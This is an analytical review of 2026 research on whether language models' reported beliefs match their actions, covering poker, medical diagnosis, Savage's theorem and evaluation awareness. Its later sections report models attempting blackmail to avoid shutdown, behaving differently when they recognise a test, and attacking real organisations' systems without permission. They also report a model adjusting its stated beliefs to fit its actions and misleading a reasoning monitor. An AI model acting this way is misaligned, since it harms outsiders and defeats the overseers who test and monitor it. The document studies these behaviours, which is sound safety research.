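When a model writes out its reasoning, an error can enter between the reasoning and the stated conclusion, or between the conclusion and the action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in Texas Hold'em poker. When models had to state their decision on a labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8 per cent. When a program inferred the conclusion from free text, the measured contradiction rates were 22 to 26 per cent, because the program often selected an action that the model had mentioned and rejected.

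To study the earlier step, Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the *pot odds* and a rule for choosing an action. Pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand as a share of the pot once that cost is added. If the pot is 100 chips and staying in costs 20, the pot odds are 20/120, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (pay to stay in). In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but then called instead of raising. It explained that its hand was only marginal.

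Haiku chose a different action from the reference in 38 per cent of decisions. Of the errors whose cause Wang could trace, a third came from misapplying the rule in this way, 38 per cent from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, and the rest were borderline. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplying the rule caused only 8 per cent of the errors.

Haiku's misapplications were too cautious in 99.5 per cent of cases, which Wang takes as a sign of hedging. But the rule makes cautious errors more likely. If staying in costs nothing, the pot odds are 0 and the rule is to raise with any chance of winning above 5 per cent, in which case the only possible mistake is to be too cautious. The 99.5 per cent figure would be more informative if reported with the share of hands in which raising was correct under the rule.

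The rule is also crude, and Haiku had written it down because the prompt required it. A good player might well just call with a 42 per cent chance against several opponents, so some of Haiku's errors may have been sensible poker. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. That drop fits either hedging or a reasonable doubt about the rule, and in both cases Haiku was able to compare the two numbers.

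### Information that the choice does not use

The remaining explanation is that a network holds the right information in a place or form that it doesn't use to choose its action. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a possible case in Qwen 2.5 7B, which was asked to spot hazards in clinical cases written by physicians. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2 per cent, but the model identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards in its written answers.

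The paper gets its gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting two figures that measure different things. The 98.2 per cent is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the 45.1 per cent depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A model could use the information to rank the cases perfectly and still miss half the hazards because its threshold for raising an alarm was too high.

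Interventions give more direct evidence. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied beliefs about the hidden states of simple random processes. In one setting, probes decoded these beliefs well from the first few layers, but patching there did not change the model's output, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation. In the small model OLMo-2-1B, such patching failed entirely. In these cases, the output must have relied on information that reached it by another route. Deb and Krishnan also cite a study of tool use in which probes could decode both the belief that a tool was needed and the decision to use one, but the directions encoding them diverged in later layers.

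Okcu and colleagues tried to redirect gpt-oss-20b by editing either its text or its activations. In one test, they combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the action from the added reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen for that map only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the choice when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5 per cent of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no action changed the choice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Because the added sentence states a conclusion, this test shows only that the model follows written conclusions. Adding a false sentence about a wall would have tested whether it also uses written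 facts.

Steering the activations at the last 12 or so tokens of reasoning produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the whole activation at those tokens with one from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases. These results can't be fairly compared with those from the text edits. The researchers chose these tokens because the activations there encoded how settled the model's decision was, which is different from which action it would choose. The rest of the reasoning, typically more than a thousand tokens, also remained available to the attention modules. As with other failed edits, the result does not show that the model did not use the information.

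Reasoning often narrows the gap between what a model knows and what it does, perhaps because writing a fact down can make it available to the computation that chooses the action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required a tool. An ordinary version of Qwen3-235B failed to use a tool it recognised it needed more often than it used one without recognising the need, and the difference was 42.6 percentage points. For the version trained to reason, the difference was 2.0 points.

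Of these explanations, the failure to combine facts has the best support, because Li and colleagues could repair it using only the system's own answers. Greedy choice is also well established for Gemma, but mainly as a reluctance to explore. Researchers have also found decisions that settle early and information that the output doesn't use. Both are plausible causes of error, but researchers have yet to show that either one makes models choose badly.

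## Do a model's choices fit the beliefs it reports?

Okcu and colleagues had to estimate both what gpt-oss-20b believed and what it valued. In another approach, researchers ask a model for a probability, observe a decision it makes on the same evidence, and test whether one reasonably rational agent could have produced both. This doesn't require inferring the model's values, and because it needs no probes, it also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

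A trustworthy report of a model's beliefs would help developers work out why it behaves badly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that fails to ask patients follow-up questions. The model may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat the questions as a burden on the patient, and the two problems need different remedies.

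### What choices reveal on their own

Decision theorists have often tried to do without the report. Savage's theorem, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, seems to recover beliefs from choices alone. It concerns an agent that ranks *acts*, where an act fixes a consequence for every way things might be. Savage's main assumptions are:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking has no cycles.
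- If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, the agent ranks them only by their consequences when it does happen.
- If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it prefers it whichever event occurs.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

These conditions, together with some technical ones, imply that the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. According to the theorem, its choices fit only one set of probabilities and only one utility function, apart from the choice of the utility scale's zero and unit.

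Savage's approach also suggests a way to measure beliefs. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between £100 if a patient recovers and £100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, then varies the share of red balls until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when 70 per cent of the balls are red, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the patient's recovery.

A bet on a patient's recovery reveals what the agent believes only if £100 is worth the same to the agent whether or not the patient recovers. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes a political expert who believes a candidate will win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She will bet on his defeat, and an observer will wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

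Savage's assumptions don't rule out such cases. In another of Baccelli's examples, a surgeon gives his wife's operation a 50 per cent chance of success, and if she dies he will enjoy money half as much. A ticket that pays £100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays £100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. His choices satisfy every assumption, but Savage's method gives success a probability of 50/75, or two thirds.

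The same thing can happen with any agent. Take any positive number k(s) for each state s and change the probabilities and utilities as follows:

P′(s) = k(s) P(s) / Σₜ k(t) P(t)

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / k(s)

The k(s) cancels when P′ and U′ are multiplied, so the agent's ranking of its actions doesn't change. This is the general form of the problem in the file example, where an observer could infer only the odds of hostility multiplied by the loss. Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities because it allows only utilities that don't depend on the state, and choices can't show whether that restriction is correct. Baccelli concludes that choices alone establish little more about an agent's probabilities than which events it must consider possible, and that a full solution needs other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the probabilities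 from the theorem may not be the agent's actual beliefs, but suggests that the best explanation of the agent's preferences is that they are.

For a language model, the obvious further evidence is its own answer. The answer then needs checking against the model's choices.

### A test that doesn't assume a goal

Yamin and colleagues test the model on patients whose diagnosis the researchers know and the model doesn't. In one conversation, the model reads a description of a patient and gives a probability p that the patient has some condition. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and chooses an action. Separating the conversations matters because, in experiments with people, stating a belief can change what they do next.

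The test asks whether a near-rational agent with belief p could have made these choices. Yamin and colleagues define such an agent as a *perturbed utility maximiser*, which sets the probability q(a) of each action so as to maximise

Σₐ q(a) [(1 − p) U(a, 0) + p U(a, 1)] − C(q)

Here 1 means the patient has the condition and 0 means the patient doesn't. The first term is expected utility. C is a strictly convex function that makes the agent's choices somewhat random, and different versions of C describe different departures from strict rationality. One version gives the exp(β × value) rule. Another penalises the agent for moving away from a default policy, as many methods of fine-tuning language models do.

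The researchers specify neither U nor C. They only require U to depend on the action and the condition, not on other details of the patient. Without this restriction, a utility function that rewarded whatever the model did would explain any behaviour.

Two testable requirements follow. *Sufficiency* means that among patients with the same reported probability, the model's action should carry no further information about who has the condition. *Monotonicity* means that as the reported probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the condition is present. Yamin and colleagues prove that data meeting both requirements could always have come from an agent that held the reported belief, provided C need only be convex, not strictly convex. A test that uses only reports, actions and outcomes therefore can't be stricter than this without assumptions about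 goals.

### Choices that no utility function can explain

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 200 patients, and then diagnoses the condition in half of them.

| Choice | Patients | Patients who have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 100 | 50 |
| Clear | 100 | 10 |

The reported probability of 0.3 matches the overall rate, since 60 of the 200 patients have the condition. But if the model believed that every patient had a 0.3 probability of having the condition, diagnosing would have the same expected utility for all of them, whatever U was. The model would then be equally likely to diagnose each patient, and the condition would be present in about 30 per cent of both the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. The actual figures are 50 and 10 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The model's choices must depend on information about the patients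 that its report leaves out.

A second model might fail on monotonicity. Suppose it diagnoses 20 per cent of patients when it reports 0.1, 80 per cent when it reports 0.5 and 30 per cent when it reports 0.9. With only two actions, the advantage of diagnosing over clearing is

(1 − p) × (advantage if the condition is absent) + p × (advantage if it is present)

This is a straight line in p, so neither it nor a near-rational agent's probability of diagnosing can rise and then fall as p increases. The same figures could be reasonable if the model had a third action, such as referring patients to a specialist. It might well refer patients most often when it reports 0.5, because it is then least sure which diagnosis is right.

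### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient and survey data, and the other two from probability models built by an expert in children's medicine. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each case five times. An AI model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

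For every model on every task, a statistical test for sufficiency found that the model's actions carried information about the patient's true condition that its reported probability did not. To measure how much, the researchers trained one predictor of the true condition on the reported probability alone and another on both the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error.

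| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the reports are imperfect but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. In the example of the 200 patients, predicting 0.3 for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.21, and using the model's choices to predict 0.5 or 0.1 reduces it to 0.17, an improvement of 19 per cent. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed patients and 20 per cent of the cleared ones had the condition, the improvement would be only 4.8 per cent, but a doctor would still care about the difference between those two groups. So even a figure like GPT-5's average can reflect a difference that matters to a doctor, and the heart-disease figures are larger for every model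 except Llama.

Noise in the reports may explain part of the discrepancy. When the researchers repeated a question about the same patient, a model's answers typically varied by about 0.1. If a model bases its choices on a steady belief but reports that belief with random error, its choices will carry information that a single report lacks. Averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test would show how much of the discrepancy this explains. The rest could come from information that models use but don't report, which would fit the finding that probes often decode more accurate beliefs than models report.

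The results for monotonicity were better. The researchers sorted the cases into five groups by reported probability and searched for any values of the three actions that would make the model's choices shift steadily in one direction. They found a clear shift in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Another six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on the fever task violated it, by a small margin. Some passes may mean little, because neither test can detect much when a model makes the same choice for nearly every patient. This may be why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored zero on both measures for diabetes.

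The probabilities a model reports can fit its choices and still be inconsistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the probability if some further finding is present and the probability if it is absent, weighted by how likely each case is. The models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor's did, and models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this test.

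Wilder, one of the paper's authors, thinks the results make it useful to describe language models as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these, and wants harder tests. That seems fair as a general description, but the heart-disease results show that it doesn't justify trusting a particular model's reports on a new task without checking them on that task.

### Asking a model what mattered

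Choices and reported probabilities don't determine a model's goal, so researchers might also ask the model what it cares about. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. They had four small models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other versions used public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to reply with its choice and the attribute that mattered most, for example "A. Safety."

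The researchers used 400 problems on each subject to fit a rule that predicts a model's choices:

ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = β₀ + Σ β(f) × (A's level on f − B's level on f)

Each β(f) measures how strongly the model's choices respond to attribute f. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The rule predicts that the model will choose B with a probability of 62 per cent, because B is safer.

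On 100 new problems per subject, the rule predicted the models' choices 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weights all attributes equally. But the attribute a model named matched the one the rule identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. Asking a model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was gave almost the same result, 61.3 per cent.

| Subject | Choice predicted | Attribute matched |
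|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |

The difference between the two columns overstates the problem. When the rule predicts the wrong option, the attribute it identifies favours that option, so it can hardly match the model's reason for choosing the other one. If none of those cases matched, the attribute matched in 76 per cent (61.0/80.4) of the cases where the rule predicted correctly. In many of the remaining mismatches, the top two attributes were nearly tied. When Freedman and Toni identified the main attribute for the option the model actually chose, the model named a different one in 42 per cent of cases where the top two contributed about equally, but in only 11 per cent where one was clearly ahead.

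When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random either. Turning on reasoning brought the named attribute closer to the rule for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three subjects. It had the opposite effect on Ministral-3-14B, whose choices also became harder to predict.

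Removing attributes from the options gave more direct evidence. In 314 cases, the attribute identified as important by the rule differed from the one the model named. Removing the rule's attribute changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, while removing the model's changed it 36 per cent of the time. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models' choices also varied between runs of the same problem. The difference still suggests that the rule is usually the better guide to what influenced the choice in such cases. A model's account of its priorities is therefore useful evidence about its goals, but it is not reliable enough to establish them.

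### What consistency leaves open

A model can be consistent and wrong, as Qwen2.5-7B was in hide-and-seek after one of its training runs. Consistency also doesn't show that the reported numbers are the model's real beliefs. Suppose a model diagnoses whenever it believes the probability is above 0.4, but always reports half the probability it believes. Its reports still rank patients in the right order and contain all the information that its choices use, so it passes both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. An observer who saw it diagnose whenever it reported more than 0.2 would infer that it considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, when the true ratio is 1.5. Even a model that reported 1 − p instead of p would pass, because its choices would fit an agent that wanted to get diagnoses wrong. Savage's problem applies here too, since with no constraint on the goal, a distorted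 belief and a distorted goal can together fit the same choices as the real ones. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Stating the payoffs in the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did, would expose the model that halves its probabilities, if it adopts those payoffs.

A model may also base its reported belief on its choice. Freedman and Toni's models wrote their choice first and their reason second, so they could fit the reason to the choice. Asking for the report and the choice in separate conversations makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. When asked for a probability, a model could first work out whether it would diagnose the patient, then answer 0.8 if it would and 0.2 if it wouldn't. Those reports would pass both conditions because they would exactly predict the model's choices.

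Changing the stakes of a decision could reveal whether a model derives its reported probabilities from its choices. If the penalty for missing a case became ten times as large, such a model would diagnose more cases and report higher probabilities, even though the evidence was the same. Yamin and colleagues ran a related check by telling models that their reported probabilities would be scored by squared error. This moved the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it moved Llama's by about 0.22, more than twice as much as repetition did. However, the announcement changed only the stakes of the report, not those of the diagnosis.

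## How does a model's belief that it is being tested change its behaviour?

Before releasing a language model, developers often test it in invented situations that give it a chance to do harm. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in such a test. This is a belief about other agents, because testers designed the test and will judge the result. Models often don't mention this belief, but researchers can strengthen or weaken it without changing the task, which makes it a good case for studying how beliefs affect actions. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will also look safer in its test results than it is.

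A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

### The effect depends on the goal

Suppose a harmful action would help a model finish its task, which is worth 2 to it, and let p be the probability it gives to being in a test. A model that cares about harm to real people might count the harm as a loss of 10 if the situation is real. The action is then worth

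2 − 10(1 − p) = 10p − 8

so this model acts only when p is above 0.8. A model that cares about what testers think might count a loss of 10 only if the situation is a test. For that model the action is worth 2 − 10p, so it acts only when p is below 0.2.

Suppose the probability a model assigns to being tested falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A model that cares about real harm stops taking harmful actions, because their effects are now probably real. A model that cares about testers' opinions starts taking them, because testers are probably not watching. A model that counts a harmful action as a loss whether or not it is being tested refuses at any probability. Experiments have produced results resembling all three patterns.

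### A correlation in the blackmail scenario

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study put models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers left the model two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail (Fortune, 2025). Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

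The software developer Simon Willison quotes the researchers' finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real. This is what one would expect if the model behaves better when it thinks testers are watching, but there are other explanations. The decision could cause the statement. A model already heading towards blackmail may write that the situation is real because blackmail would be pointless otherwise, while one heading towards refusal may mention a test as an extra reason to refuse. A third factor could also cause both. For example, if the model happens to begin by examining the emails carefully, it may be more likely to notice how contrived they are and also more likely to consider the ethics.

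A model's statements about tests are weak evidence of what it believes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that models often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that saying "this is a test" has little effect on what reasoning models do. The internal state behind such statements may matter more. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models towards a direction that represents tests made them mention being tested more often, though the size of the increase differed greatly between models.

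### Removing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took deceptive actions twice on about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of such scenarios. But the model was also significantly more likely than earlier Claude models to consider that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour could have come from better values or from better recognition of tests.

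In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. The lens showed words such as "leverage" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

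The researchers collected 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every token in a band of layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

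The unaltered model typically began by calling the situation a test of its ethics. The altered model treated the shutdown as a real threat and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In the rest, it usually reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. Recognising the test therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour, but most of that behaviour did not depend on it.

In 29 per cent of the unaltered runs, or about 52, the model did not say that it was in a test, and it still never attempted blackmail. If it had believed the scenario was real in those runs, and the altered runs show how it acts when it believes that, about four of the 52 should have ended in blackmail. The chance of seeing none is roughly 2 per cent, although runs of the same prompt are not fully independent. Either the model often recognised the test without saying so, or the edit did more than remove that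 recognition.

### Did the edit remove a belief?

The directions that Gurnee and colleagues removed are not specific to tests. In another case, "fake" appeared in the lens when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to report a software bug it had made up, and the word seems to have reflected the model's own deception. Removing the "fake" direction might therefore make a model less sensitive to wrongdoing as well as to tests. The researchers also do not describe comparing the blackmail result with the effect of removing unrelated directions.

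The researchers have evidence that the lens tracks tests. They scored activations in Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on each of the 11 sets of tests they tried. But only ten of the 16 kinds of test scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

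Anthropic's earlier experiments, reported in the system card, include the missing comparison. Researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions in its activations that might represent a test. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, such as one that responds to fake or suspicious content. Researchers found the other four by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

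In 100 invented scenarios, the unaltered model said it was in a test more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. All 14 edits made it say so less often. Some edits caused no misbehaviour, most of the others caused it in 1 to 5 per cent of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. Steering along ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results.

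The effect also depended on the scenarios. In a set about sabotaging research, the unaltered model always wrote that it was in a test, and the edits raised misbehaviour from zero to at most a few cases in 50. In a set about financial crime, it wrote this only 10 per cent of the time, and no edit made it misbehave.

An edit that makes a model mention tests less often without changing its behaviour may affect only what the model says. An edit that changes behaviour may alter the model's belief that it is being tested, or it may also weaken the model's ethics. Anthropic considers weakened ethics less likely because the paired sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which also promotes the word "fraud". When researchers suppressed this feature in a longer simulated task, the model used data marked "Do Not Use" while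 writing that this broke the rules. The model still recognised that the action was wrong, but it may have stopped believing that it was in a test or become less wary of wrongdoing in general.

Another edit moved the model away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation". In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or made its reasoning worse. The unaltered model had refused without mentioning a test, which is some evidence that an unstated belief that it was being tested had affected its behaviour.

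A model's awareness that it is being tested may also be linked to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering gpt-oss-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related ones. An edit meant to change sycophancy, scheming or evaluation awareness could easily change one of the others too.

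Even if the edits did remove the belief, that would not show that the model had been behaving well to fool its testers. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could instead remind a model of its ethical principles. Even under the most effective edits, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios.

### A model whose normal behaviour is known

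Nobody has put Sonnet 4.5 in a real blackmail scenario, so researchers can't compare the edited model with how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in one. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model whose behaviour outside tests they already knew.

Hua and colleagues first trained a model on two sets of documents. One set stated that the model writes type hints (optional labels in Python code for the kind of data a variable holds) in tests but not in deployment, meaning ordinary use. The other stated that the model knows a certain cue always means a test. They then trained the model further to write type hints in tests. The resulting model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it behave in tests as it did in deployment.

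Weakened ethics can't explain this result, because type hints have no moral significance. The researchers also computed the vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not have picked up the new habit directly. This is the clearest evidence that such an edit can change behaviour by changing a model's recognition of a test. But Hua and colleagues had trained the link between recognition and behaviour into the model. Their result shows that steering can undo such a link, but it doesn't show how strong the link is in other models.

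Changing the prompt can be more effective than changing activations at reducing signs that a model believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a special marker when it recognises a test. A line in the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering vectors, which change activations, reduced it less. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, plausibly because developers can also test a deployed model.

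### Test awareness can make a model more compliant

Recognising a test seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave less harmfully. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found the opposite effect in two other models. They trained probes to distinguish passages of reasoning in which a model suspected a test from passages in which it only worked on the task. They then adjusted the model's weights along the probe's direction to make the model more or less aware of tests.

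The compliance test used 150 pairs of harmful requests. In one pair, the model was asked to forge a transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the requests.

| Model and name used | Less aware | Unaltered | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real name | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ, fictional name | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
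| Distill-Qwen, real name | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen, fictional name | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3, real name | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3, fictional name | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen behaved as a model that cares about real harm would. They complied more when the name was fictional, and even more when the edit strengthened their awareness of being tested. Weakening that awareness in Qwen3 roughly doubled its compliance, so the awareness may have been making it comply less.

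However, Qwen3 also complied slightly more when the edit made it more aware. As in the earlier choice between diagnosing and clearing a patient, raising and lowering p should move compliance in opposite directions. Unless the small rise is noise, at least one of the edits to Qwen3 probably changed something besides this belief. The edits also differed in size, since Abdelnabi and Salem allowed those that reduced awareness to be up to five times as strong as those that increased it. Edits of the same size along random directions would help show whether the changes in compliance came from the belief, but their main experiments include none.

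The measure of compliance is also crude, because it counts any response that fills in the requested form. For example, one unaltered model filled in a fake celebrity endorsement but labelled it as fictional. When a language model instead judged whether the models had carried out written requests, steering made no significant difference.

The study also shows that the correlation between test awareness and compliance can mislead. Strengthening awareness in the forgery tasks raised compliance, even though, before any edits, QwQ carried out the request less often when its reasoning showed awareness of a test (16.4 per cent of cases) than when it didn't (38.8 per cent). Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the cases without awareness involved less harmful requests. A blatantly harmful request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse.

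A model that believes it is being tested may think that someone is checking whether it will refuse, which is a reason to refuse, or that nothing in the scenario is real, which removes a reason to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem measured these two beliefs separately, but their edits changed both. In QwQ, strengthening its awareness of being tested raised signs of the first belief from 18 to 58 per cent and signs of the second from 32 to 71 per cent.

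### When the targets were real

In all these experiments the situation was artificial, and some edits made the model treat it as real. In 2026 the reverse happened by accident. Anthropic was testing Claude models on a common cybersecurity exercise in which a model has to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected. Some of them gained access to real organisations' systems without permission.

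Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) compares three models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it had reached the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false beliefs and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It noted cautiously that the newest model had responded best.

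Anthropic retracted part of this in a longer assessment some weeks later, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. The incidents can't show how belief affected action, because different models were doing different tasks. For the assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, with altered evidence, and watched what they did.

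| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | 69% → 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% → 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% → 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% → about 45% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% → 0% |

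#### Opus 4.7

More evidence that the target company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, because it already believed the target was real. When researchers interrupted it to ask, it said so 89 per cent of the time. It also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission, reasoning that it could reach the company from the exercise and that the name nearly matched. The results of the two prohibitions show that its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission.

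That belief was not very firm. When asked for probabilities, Opus 4.7 put the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25 per cent on average. A model that cared much about avoiding harm to outsiders would check before acting on those odds, but Opus 4.7 raised ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

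#### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. At one point the model wrote that what it saw "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it decided it was probably in a simulation. It labelled evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems.

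This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The model in the exercise had been told that everything was simulated, and a good simulation produces realistic evidence, so it had some reason to discount what it saw. But that doesn't explain why its answers changed over time. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Fewer than 200 steps later, it did so in about 15 per cent, although the prompt was the same and there was more evidence.

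The reruns do not clearly show a belief failing to change an action, because Mythos 5 may have become less sure that it was in a simulation without reaching the point at which it would stop. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it said that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead just as often. It could have said this while still thinking a real target very unlikely. When researchers asked afterwards about real-world impact, the share of answers acknowledging it rose only from 10 to 17 per cent, which is within the margin of error. In the earlier example, even the model that cares about real harm continues until the chance of a real situation reaches 20 per cent.

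An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, though in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. So the belief that the system was real could control the model's actions, but only once the model was nearly certain. Given the harm at stake, the model should have stopped at a lower level of certainty.

The model also seems to have adjusted its belief to suit its action. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent. When it had admitted that harm was possible, it responded to the same question by withdrawing the admission 56 per cent of the time and by stopping or limiting its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

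A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The model's stated belief that it was being tested also misled a monitoring system that read its reasoning. The system flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning.

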